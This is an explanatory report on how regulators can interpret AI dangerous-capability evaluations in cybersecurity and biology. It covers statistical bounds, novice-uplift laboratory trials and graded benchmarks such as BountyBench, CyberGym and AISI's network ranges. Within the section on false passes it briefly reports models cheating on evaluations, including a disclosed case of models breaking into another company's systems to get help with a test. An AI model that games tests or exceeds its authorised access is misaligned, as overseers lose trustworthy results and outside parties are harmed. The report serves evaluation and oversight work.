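The formulas apply only to independent attempts, and many attempts are not independent. In HonestCyberEval, for example, the model makes five attempts per run and builds on its earlier ones, so a wrong idea at the start can spoil the other four. If all 15 attempts at a flaw fail, an evaluator who treats them as independent gets an upper bound of 18% on the success rate per attempt. But only the three runs are independent, and three failed runs give an upper bound of 63% per run. Kaur likewise counts 100 prompts from an expert red-teamer as one trial if each prompt is based on the last reply.

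Evaluators learn little about other tasks by repeating the same ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a model fails each of 14 tasks 1,000 times, evaluators can be almost certain that it can't do those 14. But with only 14 tasks sampled, the model might still be able to do up to 19% of similar ones. A regulator who wants to know about software in general should ask for more tasks before asking for more attempts at each.

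Different tasks can also fail for a common reason. Of the 14 flaws in HonestCyberEval, 11 require a web request sent through the same test harness, so a model that formats web requests badly could fail all 11 for that reason alone. Statisticians measure this dependence with the correlation ρ between results in the same group. For groups of m tasks, a common correction is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

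With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 300 attempts are equivalent to about 158 independent ones. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and that the exact formula for the upper bound needs a whole number of independent trials. A better method is a beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies from group to group. Under this method, an AI model with an average success rate of 1% has a 12% chance of failing all 300 attempts in this example, compared with 5% if the attempts were independent. The evaluator would need 430 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%.

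*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions made the standard errors of real benchmark scores up to three times as large. Software such as the library in *evalci* (2026) can make this adjustment by resampling whole groups of results instead of single answers.

No formula can correct for test tasks that differ from real ones. If a model fails a thousand times to exploit memory errors, evaluators still can't put an upper limit on how often it could exploit mistakes in login checks. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The real requests were mostly ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks.

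*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski) studies when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. In one setting, the number of tests required depends on how much the environments in the family differ. It is often more practical for a regulator to use an easier test. An upper bound on a model's success rate at a simplified task also applies to any real task that includes it, even though the test tasks are not a random sample of real attacks.

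### What to ask for

Developers' reports often leave out the numbers needed for these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI companies and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact number of trials. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, reported harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five answers to each prompt, and readers can't tell how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. None of the nine documents gave the correlation between trials.

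A regulator who receives a negative result should request:

- the number of independent trials, what the evaluators counted as one trial, and the exact number of successes
- the number of different tasks, the attempts at each, and an estimate of the correlation between related results
- the 95% upper bound on the success rate, with a second figure that allows for that correlation
- the success rate that the developer would consider dangerous, and evidence that it chose this threshold and the stopping rule before testing
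- the test's power to clear a model below that threshold
- the number of capabilities tested, including any that the developer left out of its report
- the positive control's successes and attempts on the same test, and how its ability compares with the danger threshold
- how the evaluators chose the tasks, and why a limit on success at those tasks should also apply to real attacks

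## Why passing a test says little about danger on its own

Even if repeated tests show that a model's success was not luck, that success may not matter in a real attack. Most harmless models pass the easy screen in the worked example, so passing it raises the estimated probability of danger only from 10% to 15%. A harmless model can pass because the testers gave it help that an attacker would lack, or because the step it completed is not the one that stops attackers. It can also pass without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

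### Hints and supplied files

OpenAI's o1-preview triggered 13 of the 14 flaws in HonestCyberEval, or 93%, after the testers gave it the faulty source files and told it which error to trigger. BountyBench includes a task without such hints, in which an agent has to find a flaw and prove it with a working attack. The best agent on that task, which used a later model than o1-preview, found 12.5% of the flaws.

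The missing hints may not explain the whole gap of about 80 percentage points, because the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. HonestCyberEval's flaws are all memory errors planted in one web server. BountyBench uses many kinds of flaws that people had found in real software and reported for a reward, and its agents worked with different tools. To measure the hints' effect, someone would have to run the same model on the same flaws with and without the file names.

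A test from biology, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), comes closer to that experiment. It has 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. In each task, an agent reads everything the laboratory knew at some point in a project and must choose the next experiment. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the scoring criteria. Agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

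Writing such a hint requires knowing roughly where the answer lies, so an experienced virologist might be able to do it but a beginner could not. A pass with hints is therefore more worrying if the likely attacker is an expert, and a regulator needs to know whom the test was meant to represent.

### From written questions to the laboratory

Even when a model passes without special help, the test may cover a step that was never the main obstacle. Luca Righetti, a researcher at METR, illustrated this problem in 2024 with a series of increasingly demanding biology tests. The first consists of factual questions. A model that answers them may still be unable to explain why an experiment failed, so the second covers troubleshooting. A model that troubleshoots well for experts may be little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory and doesn't know what to ask, so the third puts beginners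 in one. A fail at any stage is reassuring, but after a pass the evaluators still don't know whether the model is dangerous and have to build a harder test.

When Righetti wrote this, models already matched biology PhD students on difficult factual questions but did much worse than researchers at troubleshooting, so developers could still point to the troubleshooting results. They no longer could by early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as Righetti reports for METR (2026). About three dozen experts averaged 22% on those questions, which came from the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

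Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether people with little biology experience could use such ability. They recruited 57 people for eight sets of written and programming tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Some participants worked with models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and others had only the internet. Ten participants switched between the two conditions from task to task.

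With AI, beginners' average accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with AI scored 27.7%, more than the experts.

The models often did better alone than beginners did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while people using AI scored 25.3%. The advantage of having AI disappeared on one virology design task, where people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. The researchers had given everyone a paper describing the method, and suspect that this left participants only having to read the method, not search for it. A regulator who saw only that result might have missed that a model helps people find the right paper.

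### Trials in real laboratories

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, including Righetti, 2026) tested whether the same generation of models helped novices with laboratory work. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety filters were off, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

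The participants received goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, to assemble two loops of DNA called plasmids, and to produce a harmless virus from supplied DNA. Someone would need these skills to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI and five people without it completed all three tasks.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to insert DNA into bacteria and make the bacteria produce a protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and five used only the internet.

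| Task | Succeeded or correct without AI | Succeeded or correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (written) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (written) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Growing human cells (laboratory) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core tasks (laboratory) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Protein from bacteria, first attempt (laboratory) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The Los Alamos result is only weak evidence that AI helped. If AI had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The paper gives the control group's total after two attempts as three successes, but it reports one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two.

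The larger trial is better evidence. In it, models that could outscore most virologists on written tests did not clearly help beginners finish the work. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions, which experts write in technical language, may not reflect what a beginner would ask. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

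OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, points out that benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. A model that correctly reads a clean published image may still be unable to interpret a beginner's failed experiment.

### What a null result leaves open

A trial can find no significant difference even when one exists. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times as high with AI as without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

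The interval is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. A larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, and its members successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

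The trial does count against a large effect, since a 3.4-fold improvement, like the one on the written tasks, lies outside both ranges. The result is informative, especially as most experts had expected AI to help more. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biologists, biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of risk somewhat after seeing the outcome.

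Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a better way to support a claim of safety. Before the trial, researchers should decide how large an effect would be dangerous. Afterwards, they should run an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an effect of that size. If the limit were a fivefold increase, an example from the paper, Hong and colleagues' interval would be well below it. If the limit were a doubling, the same trial would not establish safety. Choosing the limit means judging how much harm is acceptable, and a regulator shouldn't leave that to the developer.

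Developers can easily claim too much from a small trial. Reflection tested whether its Beam model gave beginners more help than another model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a virus. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the trial had few participants, one of them a significant outlier, and no laboratory work. The company still concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". But comparing two models can show only which one helps more, and both might help much more than the internet alone.

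### The case for taking a pass more seriously

A null result also goes out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the Active Site trial to find out why people with AI had failed. It looks at plasmid assembly, where participants first had to pick the right DNA fragments from a list of 17, which someone can do entirely on a computer.

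In the AI group, 60 people requested materials and 12 finished the task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, so lack of manual skill seemed to be the main problem. But the notebooks showed that many participants had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong fragments and four more used the wrong assembly method, which left 29 who could have succeeded.

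Of the 29 people who had the right plan, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%. If the other 31 had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Manual skill still mattered, since 17 people failed even with the right plan. But the models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

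Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' lack of experience. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI has also found beginners can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to AI. That finding alone doesn't show how many would have succeeded without AI.

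Beginners may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology could benefit more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Trials with beginners also cannot show what experts can do with AI. In one project that CSIS describes, expert researchers used specially trained models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked.

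These objections make the null result less reassuring, but they do less to make a pass stronger evidence of danger. A high score on written questions doesn't show whether the next laboratory trial will find a large effect. But a regulator who dismissed the high scores because of one trial of mid-2025 models would also be relying on weak evidence.

### False passes

Some passes are not even evidence of the tested ability, most simply because the answers have leaked. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which is why the company keeps the questions of its DualChem benchmark private. People can also find leaked answers. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two of the benchmarks online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early. An AI agent with a web browser could have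 found the questions too.

A model can also earn points by taking a shortcut. In the Naptime comparison, for example, models could earn partial credit by varying the length of their answers. Testers can detect shortcuts by removing something the task requires. If they repair the flaw in a HonestCyberEval task and the model still gets credit for triggering it, the model must be earning that credit some other way.

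Cheating is harder to handle because a capable model can find ways to cheat that the testers didn't foresee. Cheating can also change a result enormously, as it did with METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A regulator who is shown a high score should ask how many of the successful runs someone checked for cheating, and what the score would be without the runs that failed the check.

False passes reduce the value of hard tests the most. Most harmless models already pass the easy screen, so a few more make little difference. But if leaked answers let 20% of harmless models pass the hard test in the worked example, instead of 2%, a pass would raise a 10% estimate of danger to about 22% rather than 74%.

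Testers should not throw out every run with cheating, because the cheating may itself require a dangerous skill. In the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models broke into another company's systems to get help with a test, which showed a more serious capability than an honest pass would have. For such runs, testers should record both whether the model did the assigned task and what it had to be able to do to cheat.

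### Whether early passes in cybersecurity came true

The early passes on cybersecurity evaluations are old enough that we can now see what followed. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, security experts still had reason to doubt that a model that needed so much help could do much damage by itself.

By 2026 newer models could. AI systems in the DARPA competition that supplied HonestCyberEval's flaws also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software, according to CSIS. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had succeeded at nearly all the longest tasks in one of AISI's test suites. The break-in that OpenAI disclosed came two months later, about 22 months after o1-preview's release. GPT-6 Astra then built a working attack on a widely used browser.

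The o1-preview score was therefore an accurate early warning of where the technology was going. Later models carried out the attacks, so the score was not proof that o1-preview itself was dangerous. A government that responded to the score by preparing defences would have had nearly two years to do so. Banning o1-preview would have restricted a model that had shown much less capability than its successors.

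This is also only one case. When models improve quickly in every subject, harder achievements will eventually follow most early passes, whether or not the test was a good one. In biology, a high score on troubleshooting questions in early 2025 came before a laboratory trial that found no significant benefit. Even in cybersecurity, AISI cautions that its results don't show how well models would do against real companies' defended systems.

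Some biosecurity experts expect biology to follow the same course. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a co-author of Zhang's, as anticipating "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio". The physical work in biology is a reason to expect slower progress, but the laboratory trials don't rule out his forecast.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

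A pass may be weak evidence of danger, but it leaves the developer without the reassurance that a fail would give. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, although it had not established that the model was dangerous. Its trials had found that the model gave beginners notable help with plans for acquiring biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues say this finding contributed to the decision, but they criticise earlier trials of this kind for having as few as eight to ten participants. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026 for similar reasons.

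Such decisions can be reasonable, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a set of safeguards costs €20 million and would prevent €1 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. The safeguards are worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 2%. In the worked example, the regulator starts at 10%, so they are worthwhile before any test. A fail on the easy screen lowers the estimate to 0.6%, and the developer can then do without them. A pass raises it to 15%, so the safeguards stay in place. The pass changes the estimate little, but it means the developer can't point to a fail, which would have been its best argument for leaving the safeguards out.

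The Active Site trial could not exclude a doubling of beginners' success, and its results came out in February 2026, well after the companies had to decide on their 2025 precautions. It therefore doesn't show that those precautions were unnecessary. Righetti, who helped to run the trial, still advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good filters take months to build and improve with use. Early use also gives developers time to reduce one of the filters' main drawbacks, which is that they block some legitimate scientific questions.

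Safeguards can fail, though. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the people with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Developers have since added other controls. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now vet users who want access to the most advanced capabilities and monitor how accounts behave. A regulator who relies on safeguards to limit the risk from a model that passes a capability test has to test the safeguards too.

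### Tests that would justify costly action

Safeguards on a public model are fairly cheap, but some responses to danger are expensive. If a measure cost €300 million in the example above, perhaps because it kept a valuable model off the market, the regulator could justify it only if the probability of danger were above 30%. A pass on the hard test would justify the measure because it raises the estimate to 74%, but a pass on the easy screen would not.

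In 2024, Righetti complained mainly that nobody was building such tests for biology. Developers responded to each pass by making the next test somewhat harder, and a model could pass every available test before anyone had a result strong enough to justify withholding the model. Righetti proposed working backwards from a test that would convince sceptics. In the ideal version, people without expertise would have three months, $50,000 and a garage-style laboratory to try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish. They would have to find the method, buy the equipment and learn the skills themselves. Half would have AI, and the other half would have only the internet.

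The Active Site trial had a control group, real laboratory work and little guidance, but the participants used a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already in stock, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one virus through the whole process. A clear benefit from AI in this trial would have been much stronger evidence of danger than any written test score, but it would not have proved that a beginner could build a weapon.

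Righetti says money is not the main obstacle to more trials. This trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. Time and skilled staff are scarcer. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was under way. Righetti suggests running trials about twice a year on several models at once, and using the results to interpret scores on cheaper tests.

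Relying on such a test alone has problems. If a test is hard enough for a pass to be convincing, a fail is not very reassuring. Trials may also underestimate what people can do with a model after months of practice. And if the participants are beginners, a model may give experts dangerous help before it passes. Righetti accepts that trials can't replace other evidence and wants studies of expert teams to begin now.

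The choice of task is just as important. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because if most people succeed without AI, the trial can't detect what AI adds. If both groups succeeded at making a virus, that would be alarming, but restricting AI models would do little to reduce the danger.

Regulators and developers also need to agree before the trial on which results would trigger which measures. Otherwise, a developer whose model passes can always say that the laboratory was too well equipped or the virus too easy. Righetti mentions an increase of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that people could now interpret, because the first trial established how often beginners succeed without AI.

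Righetti's demand is easier to meet in cybersecurity, since testers can build a realistic, properly isolated network and let a model attack it without endangering anyone outside. A run on Zero Energy takes hours, while a biology trial takes months.

For biology, Righetti's plan of releasing models between trials depends on being able to tighten their safeguards later, so it doesn't work for a model whose developer publishes the weights.

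## How graded tests show where a model fails

A model that fails to complete a realistic attack may have stopped at the first step or the last. A regulator who learns only that it failed can't judge how much would have to change for a later attempt to succeed. Graded evaluations show how far the model got, and evaluators can build them in three ways.

Grading by step divides an attack into parts and scores each part. Grading by help gives the model the same task several times, with more information each time, to find out what it was missing. Grading by difficulty uses many tasks, from ones a beginner could do to ones that would challenge an expert.

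### Equal failure rates at unequal distances

Suppose an attack has four steps, and each must succeed before the next can begin. An uneven model succeeds at the four steps 90%, 90%, 10% and 90% of the time, while an even model succeeds at every step 52% of the time. Their chances of completing the attack are almost identical:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.3%

0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52 = 7.3%

Suppose someone publishes a tool that raises the success rate on one step to 90%. If the tool helps the uneven model with its third step, that model's total rises to 66%. The even model's total rises to only 13%, and it would need the same help on all four steps to reach 66%. Raising a step's success rate from p to q multiplies the total by q/p, so the tool has the greatest effect at the weakest step, the bottleneck.

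An evaluator who recorded only complete attacks would see about seven successes in 100 runs from each model. Counting the runs that survive each step separates them:

| Model | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 90 | 81 | 8 | 7 |
| Even | 52 | 27 | 14 | 7 |

Steps beyond a bottleneck are hard to measure this way because few runs reach them. Only eight of the uneven model's runs reach the fourth step. If seven of those succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate at that step is 47% to almost 100%. Evaluators can get a better estimate by starting some runs past the bottleneck, with the earlier steps already done.

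Allowing retries can reverse the comparison. If an attacker can try each step four times and the attempts are independent, the uneven model completes 34% of attacks and the even one completes 80%. The even model is therefore closer to being dangerous when attackers can easily retry, while the uneven model is closer if someone can fix its weak step. A regulator needs to know why a step fails as well as how often.

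### BountyBench

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, measured separately how well AI agents find flaws, exploit them and repair them. They set up 25 real open-source systems containing 40 flaws that outside researchers had reported for a reward, known as a bug bounty. The rewards ranged from $10 to $30,485. Each flaw provides three tasks:

- In Detect, the agent gets the code, access to the running system and any logins it needs. It has to find a flaw and write a script that attacks it.
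- In Exploit, the agent also gets the bug report and a program that checks for one particular attack, and it has to carry out that attack.
- In Patch, the agent gets details of the flaw and has to repair the code.

One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers. It let a user delete another organisation's project because the code never checked who owned the project. In Detect, the agent has to find this flaw itself. In Exploit, it gets a description of the flaw and the identifier of a project to delete. A successful patch added one condition to a database command.

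The evaluators run each attack on the flawed version and a repaired one, and it passes only if it works on the first and fails on the second. This catches a script that always reports success, because it would do so on the repaired version too. In Detect, an agent can also earn credit by damaging the running system in ways that hidden checks pick up, such as making the server unavailable. A patch passes only if it stops a known attack and the software still works, so an agent can't pass by deleting the code.

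Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task. Some combined a model with a commercial coding tool (Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex), and the others used simpler scaffolding that the researchers had built:

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| o4-mini with Codex | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
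| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple scaffolding | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, simple scaffolding | 0% | 55% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple scaffolding | 2.5% | 40% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1, simple scaffolding | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| o3, simple scaffolding | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |

The best agent at Detect found only five of the 40 flaws, while the best at Exploit exploited 27. Every agent did far better with a bug report than without one, so finding flaws was the main difficulty.

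The Detect task requires an agent both to find a flaw and to exploit it, so a rough calculation can separate the two abilities. If o3 with Codex could exploit 47.5% of the flaws it found, it must have found about 26% of all the flaws to score 12.5%. The same calculation gives about 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the simple scaffolding. The true figures could be higher, because a bug report also makes it easier to write the attack.

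This bottleneck gave some protection against attackers who wanted to use unknown flaws. It did much less to protect organisations that were slow to install security updates, because an attacker can read a published report of a flaw and target systems that still have it.

### Adding information a little at a time

Zhang, Ji and colleagues also gave the agents information in stages. They started with no hint, which is the ordinary Detect task. Next they named the type of weakness, then added the title of the bug report, and finally provided the whole report, which is the Exploit task. Performance generally improved with more information. With no hint, only o3 with Codex had a success rate distinguishable from zero, but with the title, all eight agents did.

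Telling the eight agents the type of weakness raised the combined value of the flaws they found from $9,700 to $18,705, although two agents earned less with the hint. A few large rewards can greatly change these totals.

An attacker could easily supply that hint. The standard catalogue contains fewer than 1,000 types of weakness, so an attacker could run the agent once for each type without knowing anything about the target. Regulators should take little reassurance from a failure that disappears with such a hint. A failure that disappears only when the agent is given the full report is more reassuring, at least when the worry is unknown flaws.

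Hints can also reveal more than the testers intend. The title of one report included the flaw's public catalogue number, which Claude Code used to look up a description of the flaw online before passing the task.

### CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 software flaws from 188 projects. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs to see what breaks. In the main task, an agent reads a short description of a flaw and has to write an input that crashes the unrepaired version of the program but not the repaired one. The best agents succeeded about 20% of the time when the benchmark came out.

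CyberGym has four levels of help:

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The flawed code |
| 1 (main task) | The code and a description of the flaw |
| 2 | The same, with a record showing where the program crashes |
| 3 | The same, with the repair and the repaired code |

Level 3 imitates an attacker who studies a security update to work out how to attack people who haven't installed it.

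The low scores on CyberGym's main task show that exploiting a known flaw was not always easy for the models of 2025. CyberGym covers memory errors, which often require a carefully constructed input, and its descriptions don't explain how to trigger them. BountyBench's reports usually list the steps, and many of its flaws are simpler mistakes, such as missing permission checks. A regulator who looked only at BountyBench could have overestimated how well models exploit known memory errors.

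Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, put the stages together, using 920 flaws from 139 projects. An agent receives only the code and the tools to build it. It has to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and repair the code. In a separate test, the agent gets the triggering input and a record of the crash, and only has to make the repair. Each run had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes, except in the last row:

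| Model | Triggered a flaw | Also stopped the crash | Also kept the software working | Repair only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 44.3% | 43.8% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 39.5% | 37.9% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 66.3% | 65.0% | 62.6% | 85.8% |

Almost all the failures came at the first stage. When GPT-5.4 triggered a flaw, it completed the rest of the task 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues identify discovery as the main bottleneck, but their first stage includes both finding a flaw and writing the input that triggers it. The original CyberGym results suggest that writing the input can be difficult too.

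Money was also part of the problem. Without the spending limit, Opus 4.6's score for the whole task rose from 37.9% to 62.6%.

Agents were already getting better at finding flaws. In an earlier round with 615 of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of them when it had the triggering input but completed only 19.2% of the full tasks, a gap of 63 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, the gap had shrunk to 21 points. GPT-6 Astra's attack on a browser showed that the difficulty of finding flaws, which had limited agents in 2025, was no longer dependable protection by late 2026.

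### A network attack in 32 steps

AISI uses step scores for attacks on whole networks. The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network, has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. To do this, it must explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and analyse unfamiliar programs. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, which TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes as checkpoints along a largely sequential path.

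In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of a 32-step attack, and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 16. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. The average alone would not have shown whether the model sometimes finished or always stopped about two thirds of the way through.

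A step score can also correct a misleading fail. When the same version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, the industrial attack, it got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office computers. AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment. The fail therefore gives the operator of a power station little reassurance against an attacker who already has a way past the office computers.

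Explaining why a model stops is harder than finding where it stops. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether GLM-5.2 lacked a skill that the next step required or could not sustain a long plan.

AISI also has a set of short hacking tasks graded at four levels of difficulty, from tasks for a technical person with little security knowledge to tasks for experts. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels. This makes a general lack of skill a less likely reason that GLM-5.2 got stuck and poor planning a more likely one, although the short tasks may not cover the particular skill it needed. Evaluators could test this by starting GLM-5.2 at step 12 with the passwords and access it would have collected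 by then. If it still got stuck, planning over the earlier steps would not be the explanation.

### Which failures someone could repair

A model's weakness at one step of a task matters less if a person can take over that step. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend judging a model that acts alone by whether it completes the whole task, and one that helps a human attacker by its scores on the separate parts.

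Shi and colleagues examined 200 of Opus 4.5's attempts and found that some failed because the model lacked specialised knowledge, for example of cryptography or of how programs imitate a computer's processor. An expert could supply this knowledge, as could a search engine if someone had published it, but a beginner probably wouldn't know what was missing. Such failures are therefore most reassuring when the likely attackers are beginners and the knowledge is hard to find.

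Knowing about a flaw isn't always enough to succeed, though. In BountyBench, agents looking for flaws mentioned the correct public catalogue number in 49 runs. Only three of those runs succeeded, and in all three the report's title had supplied the number.

A skilled user can make up for a model's **poor planning** by choosing the targets and telling the model what to do next. Better scaffolding can also help, by keeping notes and dividing the work into phases. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that seven models could break into some single machines but did much worse when they had to work out which of several machines were vulnerable. That result was some reassurance about models acting alone, but much less about models directed by a criminal who could find the vulnerable machine.

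In some runs, Opus 4.5 stopped after a few ideas had failed. This should reassure regulators very little, because a user can tell the model to continue or restart it with a simple program. Shi and colleagues restarted failed tasks with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong. Opus 4.5's success rate, with no spending limit, rose from 34.1% to 41.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 10.6% to 15.4%. An attacker might not have such a good explanation, but could often see whether an attack had worked.

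A related failure is submitting work without testing it. In one BountyBench task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tested its attack, found that its account lacked permission for one step, and worked out how to do without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a similar script but never ran it, and failed. A user could tell Gemini to run the script, or could run it themselves and tell Gemini what error it produced.

A graded test can show that a model is unreliable, meaning that it can do every step of a task but rarely completes them all in one run. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models (CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it finished the attack in one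 of ten attempts.

If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a monitored network, an early failed attempt might lead defenders to shut the attacker out. The model's unreliability therefore protects well-monitored organisations much more than poorly monitored ones.

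Kimi K3 also failed all 41 tasks that required writing a full exploit, one that lets the attacker run any code on the target. The leading US models succeeded at 20. These failures look much more like a missing skill, and repeating the attempts would probably help less. Together, the results suggest that Kimi K3 was a danger to networks with easy weaknesses but much less able to break into systems that require a difficult new exploit.

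HonestCyberEval gives a model no credit for nearly triggering a flaw, so its scores hide how close the models came, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out. Triggering flaw 12, for example, requires an unusual option that reads a file backwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to trigger it with a request to a page that didn't exist. GPT-4o never identified the vulnerable part of the request, yet both models got the same score for the task.

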